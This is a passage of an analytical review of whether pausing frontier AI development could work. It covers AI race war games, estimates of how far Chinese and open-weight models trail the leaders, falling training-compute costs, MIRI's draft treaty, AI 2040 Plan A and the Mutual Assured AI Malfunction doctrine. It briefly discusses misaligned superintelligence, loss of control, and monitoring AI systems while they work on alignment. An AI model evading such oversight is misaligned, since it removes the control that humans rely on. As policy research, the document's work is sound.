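The evidence for the claim in the title is even weaker. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead, but only after rounds in which both had played safe. That difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The game also shares the main weakness of the evolutionary models, which is that a disaster hurts only the winner who took the risks.

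### War games about AI

War games are less controlled than laboratory experiments but offer more realistic choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play large technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team can take two political actions and decide how to spend its research effort, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator judges what happens. When a team deploys an AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy and any one of their systems is unsafe, the story ends badly. The designers built the objection's fourth premise, that one bad system is enough, into the rules, so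 the games are not evidence for it.

The teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team then cheated. Sometimes the facilitator told each team how hard cheating would be, given the effort put into verification, and then asked it in private whether it would comply. The teams that cheated typically had large research resources, and these are the teams a pause most needs to bind.

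Agreements also broke down for reasons that the race models leave out. When an American election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one, trust between the countries usually fell. Some governments began negotiating only when one side was about to finish, and their hurried deals often ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. Teams stole AI models and research secrets from each other so often that a leader could lose its advantage almost overnight. A lab that paused to spend its lead on alignment could lose that lead to theft in the same way.

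No team ever held back a finished system because of doubts about its safety, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players knew the risks well. This seems to weaken the case for relying on a leading lab to stop at the last moment, but the players had conditions for winning, only a few hours to play, and nothing real to lose. Someone at the end of a long game may well want to see what happens, whereas the head of a real company would have to live with a catastrophe or could be killed by it.

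Gruetzemacher and his colleagues also say that games often went better when teams paused before reaching AI as capable as people. Presumably these pauses came before anyone was about to win. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then agreed to strict verification. It also helped if each side promised to let the other keep its form of government, because a state that expects to lose its independence has little reason to let its rival finish.

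These are the impressions of three facilitators who helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and drew the lessons. They had written reports of only 17 of the 43 games, and they do not say how many agreements held. The players came mostly from AI companies, think tanks, universities and student groups in Europe and North America, so they could only guess how Chinese leaders would behave. Even real officials playing for a day would be without the lobbying, secret intelligence and fear for their careers that affect such decisions in office. War games are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

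In quite a few games, the side that was falling behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A large lead could therefore start a war in these games, whereas opponents of a pause usually treat a lead as protection against less careful developers.

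## Measurements of how quickly the remaining developers could catch up

If only the leading labs paused and the others kept up their present speed, the pause would delay superintelligence by roughly the time the others are behind. Several groups measured this lag in 2026, and most of their estimates fall between three and ten months.

### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models with a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark (a standard test) a difficulty D and a slope α. They then look for the values that best fit the known results, on the assumption that a model's score on a benchmark is

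1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. On this scale, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on easier benchmarks. Because the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlapped, the researchers could compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. They measured a follower's lag as the time since a leading model first reached the follower's capability.

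The top American labs are so close that their ranking keeps changing. On Epoch AI's scores, Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025, lost it in December, regained it in February 2026 and lost it again in March, never by more than a few points. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in April, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached two months earlier. The uncertainty in each score is larger than most of these differences. If only one American lab stopped, another would probably match it within a few months.

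Chinese labs are further back. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in Epoch AI's earlier estimate. The open-weight lag is shorter than China's, even though many of these models are Chinese, probably mainly because the Chinese average goes back to 2023 and includes the years when the gap was widest.

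A lag of four months can also make the followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI put the average gap in scores at 8 points. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is about 15 points a year. At that pace, 8 points is more than six months of progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar discrepancy with a different index. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 only 3.4 months after a closed model had, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

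### Why the figures disagree

Some reports give the gap as a small percentage, which is hard to convert into time without knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a difference of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford's AI Index. The article appeared in the same month that CAISI measured a lag of eight months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in October. On a test where the best models are near the maximum score, 3% may be most of a year's progress.

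Even when measured in months, the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, uses nine public benchmarks and eight whose questions are secret. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and those who are behind have a strong reason to do so if they want to look competitive.

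Measurements of how close a single model is to the frontier can differ widely. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular chatbot ranking, according to *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks whose results Moonshot published itself, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But it performed significantly below the newest frontier models when British and American government testers examined its hacking skills, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

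Hacking ability is closer to what pessimists worry about than a chatbot ranking is. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British institute found the most capable open models were four to seven months behind at hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months. So the overall average of four months may understate how far open-weight models trail in one of the more dangerous skills.

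All of these comparisons leave out models that labs have built but not released. The leaders may be further ahead than the public data suggest, though a secretive follower could have unreleased models too. Nobody has a good measure of how long any lab would take to reach superintelligence, which may require abilities that no current benchmark tests.

### What it takes to catch up

The largest difference between the leaders and the rest is in compute. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. By comparison, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in all of 2025, according to CAISI's (2026) assessment of GLM-5.2.

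Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models (loosely called distillation). Ho doubts that inventing better methods favours the poorer labs, because testing a new method takes a lot of compute and the richer labs can also pay for better researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

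Copying helps more, but it takes time, and rich labs can copy from the poorer labs' papers too. A lab that understood a new method on the day a rival released it might still need three months to train a model with it. Ho thinks distillation is the most useful of the three. He guesses that it can cut the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably less than ten, and that labs with a tenth of the compute therefore can't fully compete at the frontier. He says his evidence is limited.

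Ho guesses that Chinese labs have stayed about the same distance behind because the gap in compute has not changed much. American export controls and China's weaker chip industry could widen that gap over the next few years, although Chinese labs can still rent compute through the cloud. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that American AI may actually be pulling further ahead. Ho is less sure about the longer run, when China may make chips as good as America's.

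A shortage of chips can also lengthen the wait between models, and a lab's lag grows while it waits. If a lab releases a model every six months, its average lag is about three months longer than its lag at release. With a year between releases, the difference would be about six months, so halving the pace of releases would add about three months to the lab's average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. The followers' lag therefore depends partly on policy, and a government that wanted a longer pause could probably gain some of the time by restricting chips.

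A pause could also free up compute for developers who ignore it. Labs that paused would presumably want to earn money from their idle chips, and might rent them to a competitor unless the terms of the pause forbade it. Even without a pause, there is plenty of compute for others to rent, if their governments and export controls allow it. The five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

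### Whether followers would slow without a leader

The followers have learned much from the leaders. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs built similar models within months, some with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) this way.

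The leading developers behave as if others learn from them. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing data on the company's training progress gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

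Other evidence suggests that the remaining developers don't rely only on copying the leading labs. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on training their final models, which they probably wouldn't do if copying were enough. DeepSeek has invented methods of its own. During a pause, the followers would also keep what they had already learned and any open-weight models they had downloaded. No leading lab has stopped for long enough to show what its rivals would do.

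A follower can reach the level where the leaders stopped by copying them, since their published methods still exist and their models may still be on sale. Past that point it has no one to copy, and Ho considers inventing new methods the only one of the three ways that could take a poorer lab past the frontier. If the leaders stop well short of superintelligence, the followers would have to do the hardest part of the work themselves, with less compute. This weakens the second premise, that a remaining developer can get there without the companies that have paused. If the leaders stop at the last moment, as Alexander proposes, the followers have much less left to discover.

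The lags measured so far would leave little time for ordinary research. If the chance of finding a lasting remedy is 10% a year, as assumed earlier, seven months gives about a 6% chance of finding one, or about 12% if the followers moved at half speed without a leader. A pause by the American labs alone would therefore have to lead the Chinese labs to pause too, or achieve something else quickly, to change the outcome much.

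### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress lowers the amount of compute that a remaining developer needs to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimated that this amount falls by a factor of about six each year. To measure how much capability rises with compute alone, they used families of Meta's Llama models, each built with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). They also found that the capability of frontier models at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Achieving that yearly gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

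The yearly saving is very uncertain. The estimate is fourfold for one Llama family and twentyfold for another, and the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. An analysis of the most efficient models, instead of the most capable ones, gave a central estimate of about ninefold.

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it will take 10^24 FLOP after log(100)/log(r) years.

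| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Ninefold | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Fiftyfold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The number of chips needed falls at the same rate. Analysts often count AI chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in a year at 40% of that speed it would perform about 1.3 × 10^22. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 8,000 H100-equivalents for a year, and one of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 80, which would fit in a small room. These figures cover only the final run, and labs usually use more computing power on the experiments that come before it.

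The starting figure of 10^26 FLOP comes from Anthropic. On 4 December, its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than that to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better methods and that outsiders had overestimated the company's compute. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models begin at 10^25 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the lower threshold would give regulators about 15 months before a model below it could match one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

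*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest models, such as Fable, having used more. If the best model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the dates in the table would be only about seven months later at sixfold a year.

The rate may also be rising. OpenAI has published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, measured before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so better methods may not explain all of the acceleration.

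#### Catching up is cheaper than leading

Developers following the leaders can reduce the compute they need by much more than sixfold a year. This is based on Epoch AI's estimates for four models, and the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
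| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about a tenth of the compute. It slightly outperformed Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of the compute. Better methods alone can't plausibly explain savings that large in half a year. Moonshot could also learn from existing models, and Grok 4 appears to have used more compute than it needed.

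*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* uses comparisons of this sort to argue that followers' costs fall about sixtyfold a year. A critic replied that the estimate relies on models like Grok 3, whose builders used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and that catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini is different. The criticism seems right, but a remaining developer may not care whose model it matches. The low cost of matching the leaders matters for the second premise only if the leaders have already reached a dangerous level.

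### Why a pause might slow the fall in cost

The dates in the first table assume that researchers go on improving methods at the same rate, but the paused labs do much of that research themselves. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to

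(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose a pause cut the world's research compute to a tenth and left the number of researchers unchanged. Progress would slow to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its former speed. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall about 1.9-fold a year instead of sixfold, and a requirement of 10^26 FLOP today would take about seven years to fall to 10^24 instead of 2.6. That is a large gain, but it depends on a pause that covers nearly everybody and restricts research as well as training.

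A pause by one lab would achieve far less. If OpenAI did an eighth of the world's AI research and stopped, with nobody else hiring its staff or using its chips, overall progress would slow by an eighth and the wait would lengthen from 2.6 years to 2.9.

Some improvements would also be harder to discover if nobody could run large experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods bring a large benefit in big training runs but little or none in small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method reduces the compute needed by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and by 75% at 10^25 FLOP. Researchers limited to small runs might never notice the larger saving. The method would also help a small group less than a large lab, so the fall in required compute from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP may take longer than a constant rate implies.

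A limit on training alone could leave much algorithmic research running. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support Pachocki's suggestion that labs agree not to train beyond a certain level, but warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that labs would still have a reason to look for better methods and would build up discoveries they could not use. If someone leaked or stole these, a remaining developer would advance faster because of the pause. Larsen and colleagues would limit algorithmic research too. Such a rule is much harder to enforce than a limit on large data centres, because some research needs only a few chips and a good idea.

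### What a small group could do

A small group could try to train a powerful model from scratch on machines scattered over many sites, but the machines would have to exchange a lot of data over ordinary internet connections. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way, on computers on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 and less than a thousandth of 10^26. If training methods become sixfold more efficient each year, they would make up the difference from 10^26 in about four years, or sooner with larger runs. For now, a group that trains from scratch is much less likely than a Chinese company to be the remaining developer that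 catches up.

Starting from a downloaded model is far easier. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to give smaller models some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning skill. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the same rule gives about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under a month. That copy scored 62% on a set of hard science questions, against 72% for R1, and the smallest copy, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34%. Copying of this kind produces weaker versions of an existing model. Making a model that reasons better than the original usually requires a long stage of trial and error, which takes much more compute.

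The group might not need to improve the model to do harm. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did not refuse to help testers with hacking, even without this step. By October 2026, Epoch AI had used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

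These results show that a small group can soon get abilities that were recently at the frontier, but not that it could build a superintelligence, which would take a better model than any it can download. If every lab able to train such models joined a pause, the group would have to make further progress with its own compute. If even one of those labs kept training and publishing models, everyone else could start from its latest work.

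## Treaty designs meant to reach every developer

If one lab that keeps training and publishing can undo everyone else's restraint, a treaty has to cover that lab too. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They accept the objection to a partial pause, and roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

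Under the odds assumed earlier, even the longer of these delays gives less than a one-in-five chance of finding a lasting remedy. There would be more time if superintelligence is far beyond today's best models, because a follower that had caught up with those models would still be far from building it. But MIRI thinks alignment could take generations of researchers, so it wants a halt that covers everyone and can last for decades.

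### How the chip limit fits the training limit

The draft prohibits anyone from training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models, including the many that anyone can already download, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

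The main limit on training compute is low. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather set it too low than too high, because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous system.

To enforce these limits, governments would move every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites under constant monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Each can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. If they average half that speed, in a year they perform

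16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations.

Someone with the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would therefore need about four years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast and cuts the time to two years. On that assumption, clusters of different sizes would reach the limits as follows.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned above this) |
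|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years |

The timetable for registering chips follows the same arithmetic. Authorities would aim to register clusters of 10,000 on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, in each case shortly before the owner could finish a forbidden run begun when the agreement took effect. (The treaty text is stricter and gives governments 120 days to deal with everything above the limit.)

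The chip limit is less effective at preventing further training of models that people have already downloaded. Sixteen chips could reach the limit of 10^23 operations for such training in about ten weeks, so a small group could exceed it without owning a monitored cluster. Scher and colleagues say the coalition might have to lower the chip limit to eight, but eight chips could still reach the training limit in about twenty weeks.

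### Limits on research

A fixed chip limit would soon fail if researchers kept finding ways to train the same model with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold a year, half the rate that Ho and colleagues later estimated. Even at that slower rate, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years to give the same protection, and eventually the authorities would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

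They would therefore ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread over scattered machines, and into more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Anyone training a model above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and governments could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research.

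A ban on some AI research would be easier to enforce than it sounds because relatively few people do that research. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies and think that perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. Under their proposed treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the banned work, track where they work now and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary hardware would be much harder to notice.

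### Who would decide

The United States and China would form an executive council, which others might join later, and each would have a veto. This gives the ban some protection, because it stays in place unless both governments agree to relax it, but either government could also block a tighter ban. If a new training method made the 10^24 limit too high, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it for thirty days, after which both governments would have to agree.

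The veto also weakens inspections. A member that suspects a hidden data centre can request a "challenge inspection", with access within 24 hours, but the council has to approve it by consensus. Under the draft, the United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies, satellites and informants, although the refusal would strongly suggest that the blocking country had something to hide.

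### A slower race under inspection

The AI Futures Project published a rival design in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence permanently but can delay it until the world is ready. Its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments act in time and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, had argued for a Plan A over stopping alone. This is a detailed version of that plan, although it calls for more of a slowdown than a pause.

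In the plan that the blogger hardlyworking1 sets out in *Executive summary*, the two governments declare all their computing power and the whole world stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish how they build their models. Each country regulates its own companies and sends auditors to the other's data centres.

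In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that the two governments would set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, once AIs were about as good as the best human experts. Guards and other AIs would watch these systems closely while billions of copies worked on alignment. If the AIs solved it, then in about 2040 people would hand some powers to AIs they trusted, and superintelligence would follow. Otherwise, the pause could continue indefinitely.

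By most standards this would not be slow. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a world where the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The group thinks there is a 5% to 20% chance that the world does something like this. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. By these figures, the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is between 4% and 17%.

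The agreement would begin with the United States and China and eventually bind every country that has a major AI programme or makes an important part of the chips. Alexander describes the other countries as observers without much of a vote, who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. He thinks including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. But MIRI estimates that another developer could catch up in a couple of years, which suggests that their inclusion is necessary unless joint control of the chip supply holds such a developer back for much longer.

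#### Publish the research or lock it up

A secret project would find it harder to take the lead under Plan A than under MIRI's ban. Plan A lets lawful companies keep improving their models, so a cheat has to overtake them with much less compute. Under MIRI's ban, lawful developers stop advancing, and even a cheat that makes slow progress will eventually pass them. If Amodei is right that good AI can defend people against bad AI, keeping the lawful companies ahead is very important.

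If one misaligned superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, a lead offers less protection, and Plan A's published research could help a cheat build one. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic feared that researchers would find and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted to restrict what researchers may tell each other, as governments do with nuclear secrets. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, but was open to them if political support appeared. Plan A tries to slow the search for better methods but doesn't forbid people to share them.

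Another participant argued that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's labs and one lab discovered a very efficient method, both governments would learn of it and each could use it secretly. Chip counts would then offer no protection, and the agreement would survive only if both governments were too frightened of superintelligence to build it.

### Why the United States and China might agree

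According to Alexander, the plan presents Chinese agreement as plausible because China can be expected to share American worries that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and perhaps threatening human survival. It also describes China as losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve China's position. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders see themselves as losing. The United States may be eight months ahead in AI, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, drones and much else. A rising power might not accept one of the most invasive treaties in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect.

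Kokotajlo conceded in reply that his argument weakens if China catches up, but he pointed out that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries have to agree at the same time, and whichever is ahead gives up its lead. The country that is ahead therefore needs to fear AI itself enough to agree. In the simple race game described earlier, a small chance of catastrophe was enough reason to stop if the loss was much greater than the prize and each side trusted the other to stop.

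Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with hotlines and a joint declaration, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and setting binding limits only after both sides have tested the inspections. This is more realistic than a sudden ban, but the early stages would leave every developer free to continue.

Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of a worldwide deal, now prefers that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to 80,000 Hours. He thinks Chinese labs depend so heavily on American progress that slowing American labs would slow them too. The evidence on copying gives him some support, though no leading country has yet tested the idea.

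### Pressure on countries that stay out

Both designs need a way to deal with countries that refuse to join, and MIRI's begins with trade restrictions. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country outside the agreement. They would also control sales of any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in most modern phones and computers. Only members could run large numbers of AI chips without fear of attack, which is meant to encourage countries to join. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the coalition could withdraw that access too.

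Such an embargo would take time to work because it does not remove the chips a country already owns, which usually last a few years. It would work best against a country that cannot make its own chips, and it would be much weaker against China, which has a growing chip industry. Scher and colleagues say that no agreement is viable without both China and the United States, so their design is a way for two willing superpowers to control everyone else, and it offers no good solution if either refuses.

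If trade restrictions fail, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. Beyond that, the draft allows "protective actions", which include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members could take them against anyone, including another member, on credible evidence that a forbidden project is under way or about to start. They could use force only as a last resort and could not take territory. They would also have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop. The council would review each attack afterwards.

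Yudkowsky proposed much the same in TIME in 2023, and the draft adds rules for it, including that members will not treat a justified attack as aggression or retaliate. A country outside the agreement has made no such promise, so if it has nuclear weapons, the coalition would have to risk a nuclear war to stop a project that might not be dangerous. That risk could be acceptable to someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but not to someone who puts the danger at 1%.

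#### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and secret tampering, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and finally bomb them. A state that expected this would have little to gain from trying.

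Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective, because armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities it would forbid. Without inspections, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires less trust, but states have to make clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack, keep data centres away from cities, and be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

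States may find it hard to tell when to attack. In an exchange under *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic of Plan A pointed out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas the warning of an AI takeoff would come from experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves". A state might strike too late, strike a harmless project, or use the danger from AI as an excuse to damage a rival's economy. In the Intelligence Rising war games, the side falling behind quite often attacked the leader, which suggests that some states would need little excuse to attack.

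Sabotage may also only delay a project. After one attack, a government could rebuild underground, spread its chips over many sites or guard them better. MAIM would deter a state from racing ahead alone, but two states advancing side by side would have no reason to attack each other, even if both were about to build something they could not control. MIRI considers that loss of control the main danger. A treaty with numerical limits is better in this respect because it forbids the project no matter who runs it, and counting chips is easier than recognising a bid for world domination.

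#### Data centres as hostages

Plan A includes a milder kind of sabotage, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. It warns that a deal would make a later race faster, because the world would keep building data centres while the deal lasted. If the deal broke down, developers might have ten or a hundred times as much compute as when it was signed. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the computers that the other had added since the deal began. Each could hold a switch that disables the other's new computers, or those computers could be placed in a third country within its reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

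This would kill fewer people than bombing Beijing or Virginia, but Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that it could make a crisis worse. Nuclear submarines deter an attack because they would survive it and could still fire, whereas the enemy could switch off these data centres, so each side might feel pressure to act first in a false alarm. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when both have governments that could refuse to host the data centres or seize them.

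The critic of Plan A adds that a country might destroy everyone's computers for reasons unrelated to safety. If the American economy came to depend on AI far more than China's, China could gain by triggering the destruction, and American officials would foresee this before signing. Neither objection rules out the idea, but the computers at risk would have to be about equally valuable to both sides, which would be hard to maintain while both economies were doubling every year.

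The critique also objects that governments would have no procedure for settling disputes short of this. In Plan A's example, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AIs that learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China gives in. Kokotajlo answered that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even this one would be much better than the current situation. MIRI's draft handles this better because a new method stays off the approved list until both governments accept it.

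### Surveillance

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 written debate on pausing AI and later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued that an indefinite pause would eventually require something like a worldwide police state. He reasoned that as computers and methods improve, more people could build a dangerous AI, so the authorities would have to watch more people.

MIRI's proposed ban on research partly addresses this, because if methods and chips stop improving, the authorities can keep watching large data centres and leave home computers alone. The most intrusive measures would then apply only to a few thousand specialists, but they would be severe. The state would control what these specialists may study, teach and publish, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If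 research continued despite the ban, the authorities would still face the choice that Barnett described.

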